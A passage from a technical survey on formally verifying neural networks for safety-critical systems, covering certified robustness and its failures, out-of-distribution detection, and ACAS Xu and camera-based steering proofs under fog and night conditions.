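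The two-neuron network meets Cheng's premise. Its features at the training point (0.5, 0.1) are a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. With κ = 0.1, a lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and b between 0.5 and 0.7, so the output a − b + 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the label is 0.3 and Δ is 0.2, the loss is zero and the theorem applies.

The ordinary certificate at the same point, with ε = 0.1, is also true. The point (0.5, 0.3) is inside the ODD but 0.2 away from the training point. Its features are 0.2 and 0.8, so neither guarantee covers it, and f = 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1.

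The certified square covers 4 per cent of the ODD, but the requirement that f stay above 0 fails on about 72 per cent of the ODD. Increasing the radius doesn't help, because any square around (0.5, 0.1) with a radius of 0.15 or more contains a counterexample. With only two inputs, one could cover the whole ODD with 25 squares the size of the certified one and find the failures quickly, but camera images would require far too many neighbourhoods to check.

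### Proofs that a wrong answer is stable

Researchers can check a certified label against the true one on a test image, but not on a camera frame from the road, which comes without a true label.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which alters a photograph so that the network gives it a wrong label. The altered image lies well inside the region of that label, so it receives a large certificate. The alteration must be larger than the original photograph's certified radius but still hard to notice. The attack therefore penalises changes that are not smooth, that shift the average colour, or that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting alteration looks like soft shading. Against randomized smoothing, the attack optimises over 400 noisy copies of the image at once.

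On CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.5, the wrongly labelled images with spoofed certificates had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. The spoofed radii were larger at all four noise levels on this dataset. The paper's summary extends this result to ImageNet, but its figures there are mixed. At σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.31 for the spoofed images and 0.30 for the unaltered ones, while at σ = 1 it was 0.64 for the spoofed images and 1.04 for the unaltered ones.

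Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with interval bounds. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 33 per cent of the attack images were misclassified but still certified, while only 28 per cent of ordinary test images were correctly classified and certified.

These certificates are all valid, since each wrong label is stable within the radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out more generally that adversarial examples can be certified too, so a certificate alone cannot distinguish them from clean images.

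Certificates may mislead less often in ordinary driving, where no attacker is searching for images that earn large certificates. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested how well certificates indicate correctness without an attack. They trained small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs, verified test images without using the labels, then compared the results with the labels. In their example, accepting only images with a certificate at a small radius reduced correct answers from about 90 to 80 per cent of all images, and wrong answers from 8 to 2 per cent. A missing certificate is therefore a useful warning in familiar conditions, presumably because many errors there occur close to a decision boundary.

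### What pixel-wise sets leave out and let in

A pixel-wise set with ε = 8/255 excludes many changes that a driver would barely notice. Thin fog that brightens dark tarmac by 30 steps puts the image outside the set. Shifting the view sideways by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of a lane marking from black to white, a difference of 255 steps. Verifiers can handle sets built from fog or camera pose, but only with a different specification.

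A pixel-wise set may also contain images for which a different label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues looked for such cases among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN finds, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In one, the original handwritten 0 already looked somewhat like a 6, and the network classified the altered image as a 6. This classification violates local robustness, but few people would call it a mistake.

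Checking every image by hand would take too long, so Afzal and colleagues used other networks to label the images. For MNIST, they used nine classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them assigned. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, this method marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9 per cent) as false positives. For a CIFAR-10 network, the share was 1.95 per cent.

Manual inspection reclassified 13 of the 48 supposed false positives as real errors and 44 of the supposed real errors as false positives. That made 79 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples, or 11.4 per cent, false positives (the paper's figure of 12.86 per cent doesn't match these counts). When Afzal and colleagues changed the specification to allow any label the classifiers had accepted for the original image, the share of false positives fell to 3.2 per cent.

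So a failed proof at a data point does not always mean that the network has a fault. The opposite case matters more for safety, because if some image in the set really has become a 6, a certificate for the label 0 guarantees that the network misclassifies it. This is probably rare at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, since such small changes can hardly turn a clear 0 into a clear 6. Afzal and colleagues' examples involve digits that were already ambiguous.

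### Robustness at every input

Requiring local robustness at every possible input does not avoid the need to choose data points. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that no classifier with at least two labels in use can satisfy this requirement. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label has to change somewhere. Inputs with another label lie arbitrarily close to the point where it changes, so the classifier isn't robust there for any ε above zero.

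Their example has a single input. The training points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard program learned a threshold of about 0.6946. The classifier is robust at the training point 0.7 for any ε below 0.0054, but it is not robust at the threshold for any ε.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that efforts to certify robustness are futile, writing that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". They also criticise the neural network verification competition for testing robustness at randomly sampled data points.

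A certificate at 0.7 with ε = 0.005 covers only the inputs between 0.695 and 0.705, and it remains true even if there is a problem elsewhere. The competition's verifiers check robustness at particular inputs, not at all of them. The proof does show that certificates at sampled points do not imply robustness everywhere.

The proof also assumes that every point in the input space can occur. If the real inputs of different classes were always well separated, a classifier could be robust at all of them, because its boundaries could run through regions where no real input falls. Izza and Marques-Silva discuss restricting the input space in this way but leave a full analysis to future work. On a road the separation is doubtful, because a pedestrian comes into view gradually from behind a van, and the correct label has to change at some point.

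Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the impossibility by letting the network abstain. Their definition of global robustness requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The network computes an extra score for abstaining:

abstention score = largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all labels i other than j

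where j is the winning label, yᵢ is the score of label i, and Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound for that score. This is the highest score a competitor could reach within distance ε, plus the most that the winner could lose. If it exceeds the winner's score, the network abstains. If it doesn't, the winning label provably holds throughout the neighbourhood.

Running this check with ε/2 is enough to keep inputs with different labels ε apart. If two inputs within ε of each other passed the check with different labels, their midpoint would lie in both neighbourhoods and would need both labels at once.

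The check makes a classifier abstain on some inputs that it would have classified correctly. With a separation of ε = 0.02, the classifier with the threshold at 0.6946 abstains within 0.01 of the threshold, which includes the training point 0.7. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the network of Leino and colleagues classified 77.0 per cent of images correctly without the check, but only 58.4 per cent were both correct and certified. With the check, it therefore withheld correct answers for 18.6 per cent of all images. For the 2026 networks of Hu and colleagues, the difference at the same radius is about 12 percentage points.

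There are other ways to weaken the requirement. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that any classifier becomes globally robust if it abstains outside a region where it is known to be stable. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold for which this holds.

A network can be robust everywhere in its ODD and still be wrong over most of it. The impossibility proof does not apply when the output is a number, because the output can change gradually. In the two-neuron network, moving each input by at most 0.1 never changes f by more than 0.2, whatever the starting point. With a tolerance of 0.2, the network is therefore robust at every input in its ODD, but it violates the requirement on 72 per cent of those inputs.

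### Certified networks in fog and snow

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same problem, and recommended testing defences on benchmarks of corrupted images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested randomized smoothing this way in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

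Sun and colleagues measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero whenever the network predicted the wrong label. Three training methods did relatively well under pixel noise and JPEG compression, but under fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, the average radius fell by up to 54 per cent at the highest severity. Other networks, trained for robustness without certificates, stayed accurate on these images, so Sun and colleagues argue that the images were not simply too hard.

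A second experiment suggests that the cause is how quickly the corruption varies across the image. Sun and colleagues added wave patterns of a fixed ℓ2 size and varied their frequency. For all three methods, the average radius stayed below 0.3 when the pattern varied slowly, as fog does, and was high when the pattern changed from pixel to pixel. This is probably because the networks learn from images with independent noise in every pixel, which is much more like the rapidly changing patterns.

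A certificate computed for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image. But fewer foggy images receive a certificate with a correct label, and the certified radii are smaller, so certified accuracy measured on clear images does not apply to foggy ones. Sun and colleagues describe the guarantees as fragile. Training on images altered at many frequencies reduced the problem, with an average gain of 18.3 per cent over other methods on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

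Franco and colleagues later examined whether certificates still distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the images change. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The results below are for their best network, which was adversarially trained.

| Test images | Accuracy | AUC of certificates |
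|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 54.4% |

On the scaled images, the network was wrong most of the time, and its certificates were little better than chance at indicating which predictions were wrong. Franco and colleagues had found the certificates useful for this on ordinary test images.

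### Checking the premise during operation

A proof at a training image does not cover distant inputs, so engineers can check each input as it arrives. The vehicle might compute a new certificate for every frame, measure how far the frame's features are from those in the training data, or run a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

Certifying every frame removes the dependence on training points, but a camera that takes 30 frames per second leaves only 0.033 seconds for each. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds with a precomputed Lipschitz bound. Randomized smoothing took 36,845 seconds on the same images, or 3.7 seconds each. Franco and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to check 1,000 images at a single radius on their largest network with GPUPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation, or 1.2 seconds per image. Of these three methods, only the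 Lipschitz bound would keep up with the camera, and camera images are much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

A fast certificate still proves only that the predicted label stays constant, and it can be easiest to obtain for inputs where it is least informative. Franco and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's prediction can be certified for almost any input once that input is multiplied by a large enough factor. Far enough from the origin, scaling the input further no longer switches any neuron on or off, so the network is linear and the gap between its scores keeps growing. The two-neuron network shows this effect with the sign of f as the label. At (5, 1), f is −1.5 and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.75. At (50, 10), the radius is 9.75, although the network has learned nothing about such inputs.

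Franco and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values have a maximum, so no camera image can be arbitrarily far away. Their experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. In one, they used certificates to tell traffic signs from CIFAR-10 photographs. The traffic-sign network had also been trained on unrelated photographs to make it unsure about anything that wasn't a sign. The AUC was 18.9 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the photographs received certificates more readily than the signs. Standard detectors on the same network scored nearly 98 per cent or more. Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with such a detector.

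Monitoring the features directly checks the premise of Cheng's theorem. If a live image's features lie within κ of a stored training image's, and the stored image's loss term is zero, the theorem guarantees an output within Δ of the stored label. But the monitor may raise an alarm on almost every input. On the two-neuron network with κ = 0.1, it would accept only 2 per cent of the ODD, although the requirement holds on 28 per cent. It would correctly reject (0.5, 0.3), but it would also reject many inputs that the network handles well. And it would fail to reject the night image whose features match those of a daylight image with a different lane centre.

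Practical detectors use a softer criterion, often the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to the usual spread. Franco and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 39 per cent of images of letters. For a traffic-sign network with adversarial training, it accepted 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs.

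Training on unrelated photographs reduced this to below 1 per cent for all the standard detectors. However, those photographs came from ImageNet and, like the test photographs, showed everyday objects. The result shows that a network can learn to reject a kind of image it has seen, but it is weaker evidence that the network will reject a kind nobody thought to include in training.

Fang, Li and colleagues study when out-of-distribution detection can be learned in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their 2022 paper. A detector trains only on familiar data and then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every mixture under consideration.

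Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general if they may overlap with familiar ones. Even without overlap, it is impossible for some combinations of inputs and classifiers. Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the result does not help an engineer estimate how much data would be enough.

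Fang and colleagues also give an exact condition for learnability when the number of familiar distributions is finite. They conclude that detection can work when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds the earlier theory too pessimistic. Several impossibility results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but makes it harder to predict how much data a particular system needs.

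Fang and colleagues also define unfamiliar inputs as those from classes absent from training. A wet road at night doesn't fit that definition because it contains the same lanes and cars as a dry road by day, yet an ODD includes many such inputs. Even a perfect detector for these conditions would not make the network work in them. If the motorway system hands over control on every wet road at night, it is safe only because it doesn't operate in part of its stated ODD.

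## Proofs over described operating conditions

When a few numbers describe every situation in an operational design domain, a proof can cover the whole domain without reference to any data point. Like the two-neuron network, some real networks take a few numbers as input instead of pixels.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Forty-five small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, can replace the table.

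Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them are limited to fixed values, five for the previous advice and nine, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

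*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a sound and complete verifier and applied it to ten properties of these networks. Earlier certification work included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a wrong answer on an input that falls between those tested.

Property 3 concerns an aircraft that is close, straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition consists of five ranges:

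- Distance: 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- Direction: within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- Relative heading: at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is exactly head-on
- Own speed: at least 980 feet per second
- Other aircraft's speed: at least 960 feet per second

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The verifier searches the five ranges for an input that violates this. Where necessary, it splits neurons into their two states, much as branch and bound does, until it has found such an input or excluded every case. The property applies to 42 of the networks, all except the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The verifier proved the property for all 42 in 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network.

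This proof holds for every combination of values in the five ranges, however far it lies from any training example. But the ranges are narrow: if the widest ranges in the ten properties are taken as the full domain, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of its volume. It also covers approaching headings on only one side of head-on, since the mirror-image headings have values near −π, outside the range. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, while a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. The proof therefore shows that the advice is sensible, but doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. *Reluplex* leaves that proof to future work.

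Property 7 has the widest ranges, covering any distance up to 60,760 feet and every direction and heading. It rules out strong turns when the vertical separation is large, and the verifier timed out on it. The verifier proved Property 1, the earlier example about a slow and distant aircraft, on 41 networks and timed out on four. Verifiers are now much faster. The 2026 competition still includes the ten properties, now as 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds for each problem, whereas some of the original runs took days.

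Two properties failed, for different reasons. Property 8 requires a particular network to continue advising a weak left turn or declare the situation clear. The verifier found an input where the network did neither and also disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is slow and distant. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but here the specification was wrong. The developers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

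### Ranges from engineering knowledge and from data

In 2023 the European aviation regulator EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), on proofs as evidence for learned functions in aircraft. Collins Aerospace also proposed a benchmark for the verification competition, with three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last from a series of sensor readings. The benchmark's description cites ForMuLA for the view that checking a model's correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that it has no unintended functions.

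Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as having robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" properties. The robustness properties start from a recorded set of readings and let between 2 and 16 of them vary by 5 to 40 per cent. The monotonicity properties shift recorded readings by 5 to 20 per cent. An if-then property gives a range for each input, without starting from recorded readings, and requires the predicted lifetime to lie within an expected range. Someone has to know the right answer for all those inputs in advance, which is plausible for a worn bearing because engineers understand how bearings wear out.

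Data can suggest suitable ranges when nobody knows them. Grese and Pasareanu describe the DeepSafe technique in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems. DeepSafe groups data points with the same label into clusters, then uses a verifier to find a radius around each cluster's centre within which the label cannot change. They expect these regions to be larger than those around single points. But the regions still lie where the data are, so a condition missing from the data gets no region.

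### Safety over an entire state space

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time, but a controller has to keep a vehicle safe over many steps. A state can satisfy every limit now and still lead to a violation later. For instance, a car may be within its lane but drifting outwards too fast to recover.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle this by training a second network, V, to separate safe starting states from the rest. Let h(x) be at most 0 when state x respects the safety limits, and let f(x) be the state one time step later under the given controller. For every state x in the state space, the verifier has to prove that

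- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

The first line means that every state in the region where V ≤ 0 is within the limits. The second means that no single step under the controller takes the vehicle out of this region. A vehicle that starts inside the region therefore stays within the limits at every later step.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which the competition calls cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions. In the lane-keeping task, the state is the car's lateral position, heading, lateral velocity and rate of turn. The forward speed is fixed, so a proof covers only that speed. Yang and colleagues obtained verified networks for all nine tasks. They note that the computation needed for verification typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than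 two hours to verify.

A proof over the whole state space can be worthless, because if V is positive everywhere, both conditions hold trivially and the certificate covers no starting states. Each round of training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region the certificate covers, and in some experiments the region disappeared. Researchers therefore have to report the region's size along with the proof.

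Where a task's dynamics f were nonlinear, Yang and colleagues trained another network to imitate them and carried out the proof on the imitation. They acknowledge the mismatch with real robots and treat the imitation as the system to be verified. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a manufacturer would need to know how far the real vehicle's behavior can differ from the imitation's.

### Comparing two copies of a network

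A verifier can also prove global robustness. For a network that outputs a number, this means that whenever two inputs in the domain differ by at most δ in each value, the outputs differ by at most ε. To prove this, it gives two copies of the network separate inputs, limits the difference between the inputs to δ in each value, and looks for the largest difference between the outputs.

This takes a lot of computation, because there are twice as many neurons and the inputs range over the whole domain. Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, found that the verifier from *Reluplex* took 2 seconds for a network with 8 hidden neurons, 130 seconds for 12 and 8 hours for 16. Neither that verifier nor another exact method finished within a day on a network with 64.

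Their own method computes an upper bound on ε instead of the exact value, and links the two copies at intermediate layers. The two-neuron network shows why links help. Suppose each input can differ by at most 0.1 between the copies. Interval arithmetic on one copy puts f between −1.5 and 1.5, so without links the outputs could differ by as much as 3. With links, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ can each differ by at most 0.2 between the copies, and a ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2. On four small networks, the method's bounds were 13 to 40 per cent above the exact values, and it took 3.5 hours on a network with 5,824 hidden neurons.

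Wang and colleagues used the result in a simulated cruise control. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from a 24 × 48 pixel image, and a controller sets the acceleration. A separate calculation showed that the vehicle stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14 (in the simulation's units). For changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, they proved that the estimate moves by at most 0.0568. They added 0.0730 for the network's error on unaltered images and concluded that the system is safe because the total, 0.1298, is below 0.14.

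The 0.0568 figure is proved for every image in the input domain, but the 0.0730 figure is only the largest error found in a dataset. If the network were wrong by 0.084 on a single image outside that dataset, the argument would fail.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial changes of 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but no accident occurred. At 10/255, about 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state. These results agree with the proof and show that the assumed limit on the changes matters.

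### Describing images with a few parameters

No established method exists for mathematically modelling the wide range of possible real-world images, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024). Researchers instead look for a function that turns a few parameters into an image, then verify the network over ranges of those parameters.

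Camera position is one such parameter. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, from which a program can compute the image at any camera position. The networks assign one of 20 labels to each image. In the version that Ladner and colleagues describe, the camera moves along one axis or rotates about another, by at most, for example, 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. A car at 100 km/h moves about 0.93 metres between frames of a camera that takes 30 per second. A proof for 0.00001 metres in either direction covers 0.00002 metres, so covering the distance between frames would take about 46,000 proofs.

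The benchmark also loses part of the advantage of having a single parameter, because it gives the verifier a lower and an upper limit for each of an image's 5,376 colour values and lets each value vary independently within those limits. The resulting set contains many images that no camera movement could produce.

Including the generator in the verification problem avoids this. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verified a controller that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its wing. The controller receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

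Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A generator produces images while a second network tries to tell them from the originals, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator's four inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which are numbers without a fixed meaning that account for the remaining variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. They distilled the generator into a simpler ReLU network and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network maps four numbers to a steering command, and ordinary verifiers can handle it.

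The proof also covers the aircraft's movement. Katz and colleagues divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier bounded the smallest and largest steering command over all values of the latent variables. They then used these bounds in a model of the aircraft's motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves takes the aircraft off the runway.

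The controller passed for any starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. Cells near the edge where the aircraft points away from the centreline remained inconclusive, probably because it has no time to turn back. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

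These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well those images match the originals, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image. For the generator they used, the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another version they trained produced only the stretches between the centreline dashes. A verifier would accept that version just as readily, and the proof might be easier because there are fewer different images to cover.

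Katz and colleagues also changed the set after seeing the first verification results. The generator often drew unrealistic images near the limits of the latent variables, so they reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the latent square. The distances between the generated and training images hardly changed, which supports the decision. But the comparison uses only training images, which come from 200 metres of one simulated runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work, so the result doesn't show how the controller behaves on a wet runway at night.

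### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published the most direct attempt to prove something about driving conditions missing from the training data. They used two roads from the driving simulator CARLA, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. A network steers a simulated Tesla using one camera, at a constant 20 miles per hour. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons.

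At each of a series of camera positions along the road (they call them poses), the simulator renders the scene once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. Blending the two images gives

image(s) = clear image + s · (fog image − clear image)

where the strength s runs from 0 to 1. The blend is linear, so a verifier can treat s as the only input. Ghalan and colleagues divide the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and use CROWN, the linear-bound method, to limit the steering command on each. Narrow intervals keep the bounds tight. With only four, the bound for one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance.

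The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) on each side. A steady steering error Δδ turns the car away from the lane's direction at a rate of vΔδ/L, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The heading error therefore grows in proportion to time, the sideways speed grows with it, and after T seconds the car has moved sideways by

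y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees, or 0.012 of the network's maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, moves the car sideways by the full 0.668 metres. T is how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose its value based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value for the arterial road.

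A single bad frame does little harm if the next ones are fine. The criterion therefore uses how far the steering deviates from its value on clear images, averaged over all poses (133 for the arterial road). The condition's strength may differ from pose to pose, and the network passes if no combination of strengths pushes the average deviation beyond the tolerance.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Worst distance from lane centre when driven | Verdict of the proof |
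|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 1.32 ft | certified |
| Highway | Clear | Night | left the lane | refused |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | left the lane | refused |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft | certified |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft | certified |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft | certified |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | left the lane | refused |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | left the lane | refused |
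| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | left the lane | refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 1.95 ft | refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 1.00 ft | refused |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 2.19 ft | certified |

The verdict matches the driving test in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial road cases. It matches in every case for the networks trained only on clear images, which included no fog, night or low sun. However, only one of those networks' six cases was a pass, and it was on the road that Ghalan and colleagues used to choose T.

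Ghalan and colleagues use two of the arterial failures as their main example. For the network trained on clear images, the average deviation at full strength was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so the network would have passed a test on only the fully foggy and fully low-sun images. The deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, where it exceeded the tolerance, reaching 1.01 at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 at s = 0.60 in low sun.

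### How much the steering proofs establish

That conclusion doesn't fit the driving tests. The laps used fog and low sun only at full strength, and the car left its lane on every one, so images at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60 can't have caused the departures. An ordinary driving test had already exposed both failures. However, the criterion, applied at the strength actually driven, would have passed two networks that leave their lane. The highway network trained on clear images seems to be a third case, because it left its lane in low sun although no single strength took its average beyond the tolerance. Nobody has yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

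The averaging may be part of the explanation. The poses are about 14 metres, or 1.6 seconds, apart. If the steering is wrong by twice the tolerance at three successive poses on a bend, the formula above implies that the car would go well out of its lane, but the error adds only 0.045 to an average over 133 poses. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single frame instead, but this rejected networks that drive well. An average over a few seconds might work better than either. A certificate currently limits the average deviation over a lap, and only the driving tests show whether a car within that limit stays in its lane.

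The choice of T also matters more on the arterial road than on the highway. The highway verdicts all stay the same over a wide range of values, including the 1.5 seconds a surprised driver typically needs to react. On the arterial road, lowering T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the deviation of 1.01 in fog just within the tolerance, because the tolerance is proportional to 1/T². At 1.5 seconds, the deviation in fog would fall to 0.66, while the deviation in low sun would fall from 1.87 to 1.23 and remain outside the tolerance.

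The network trained on mixed images drove cleanly in fog and at night on the arterial road but was not certified in either case. No single strength of either condition took it beyond the tolerance, but the described set allows the strength to differ from pose to pose. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths for which the average reached 1.179 and 1.210 times the tolerance. These patterns are counterexamples within the described set, so no sound verifier could have certified either case. It is less clear whether they matter, because real fog, though often patchy, would have to thicken and thin in just the right places to push the steering the same way along the whole road. The proof did certify the same network in low sun, where it used up the entire 2.19 feet.

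The main advantage of Ghalan and colleagues' proof over sampling ten strengths at each of 133 poses is that it also covers the strengths between the ten, and it needs only a few minutes on one graphics processor. They stress how much one calculation covers, since the sampled strengths alone would give 10¹³³ combinations, which would be impossible to drive. But 1,330 runs of the network are enough to find the worst of those combinations, because the criterion is an average and each pose has its own strength, so one can find the worst strength at each pose separately.

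A blend also differs from thinner fog. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones because the light that gets through it falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog replaces 10 per cent of the light from a nearby patch of road and 90 per cent of the light from a distant one. Fog of half the density would replace about 5 and 68 per cent. A blend would need an s of 0.51 to match the nearby patch and 0.76 to match the distant one, so no single blend reproduces the thinner fog.

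Small differences of this kind can affect a network's output. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848 on the road area). But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they dropped the formula. They report no similar comparison between the blends and fog of intermediate density. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

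### Whether the set contains the real conditions

In each of these studies, the verifier proves that a property holds for every member of a described set, but someone else has to show that the set contains what the system will meet. This is comparatively easy for ACAS Xu because every encounter with one other aircraft reduces to the seven quantities, so an engineer can check whether a recorded encounter falls within the ranges the proof covers. Sensor errors and encounters with two other aircraft need separate arguments.

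A camera image can't be checked against a list of ranges in this way. One could measure how far real images lie from the nearest image in the set, as Katz and colleagues did with training images, and then prove the property for everything within the largest distance measured. But if one measures 10,000 images, the next may still lie further from the set than any of them. The claim that it won't is statistical, and it holds for the mix of conditions in which the images were collected.

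The networks that Ghalan and colleagues trained on clear images had never seen fog, but the verifier could assess them in fog because the simulator supplied foggy images for the specification. A proof can therefore cover a condition that is absent from the network's training data, provided that someone has images or a trustworthy model of that condition. For the motorway system on a wet road at night, with spray from a lorry, the engineers would need to supply images or a model of both the darkness and the spray, and to show that simulated spray affects the network's steering as real spray does.

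## Proofs for camera images and large networks: limits of scale and soundness

A proof over described conditions needs a model of every condition it covers. Without such models, an engineer could try to cover the operational design domain with local certificates, using enough data points that every possible input lies close to one. The two-neuron network would need only 25 points, but the number grows very quickly with the number of input variables.

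### Counting neighbourhoods

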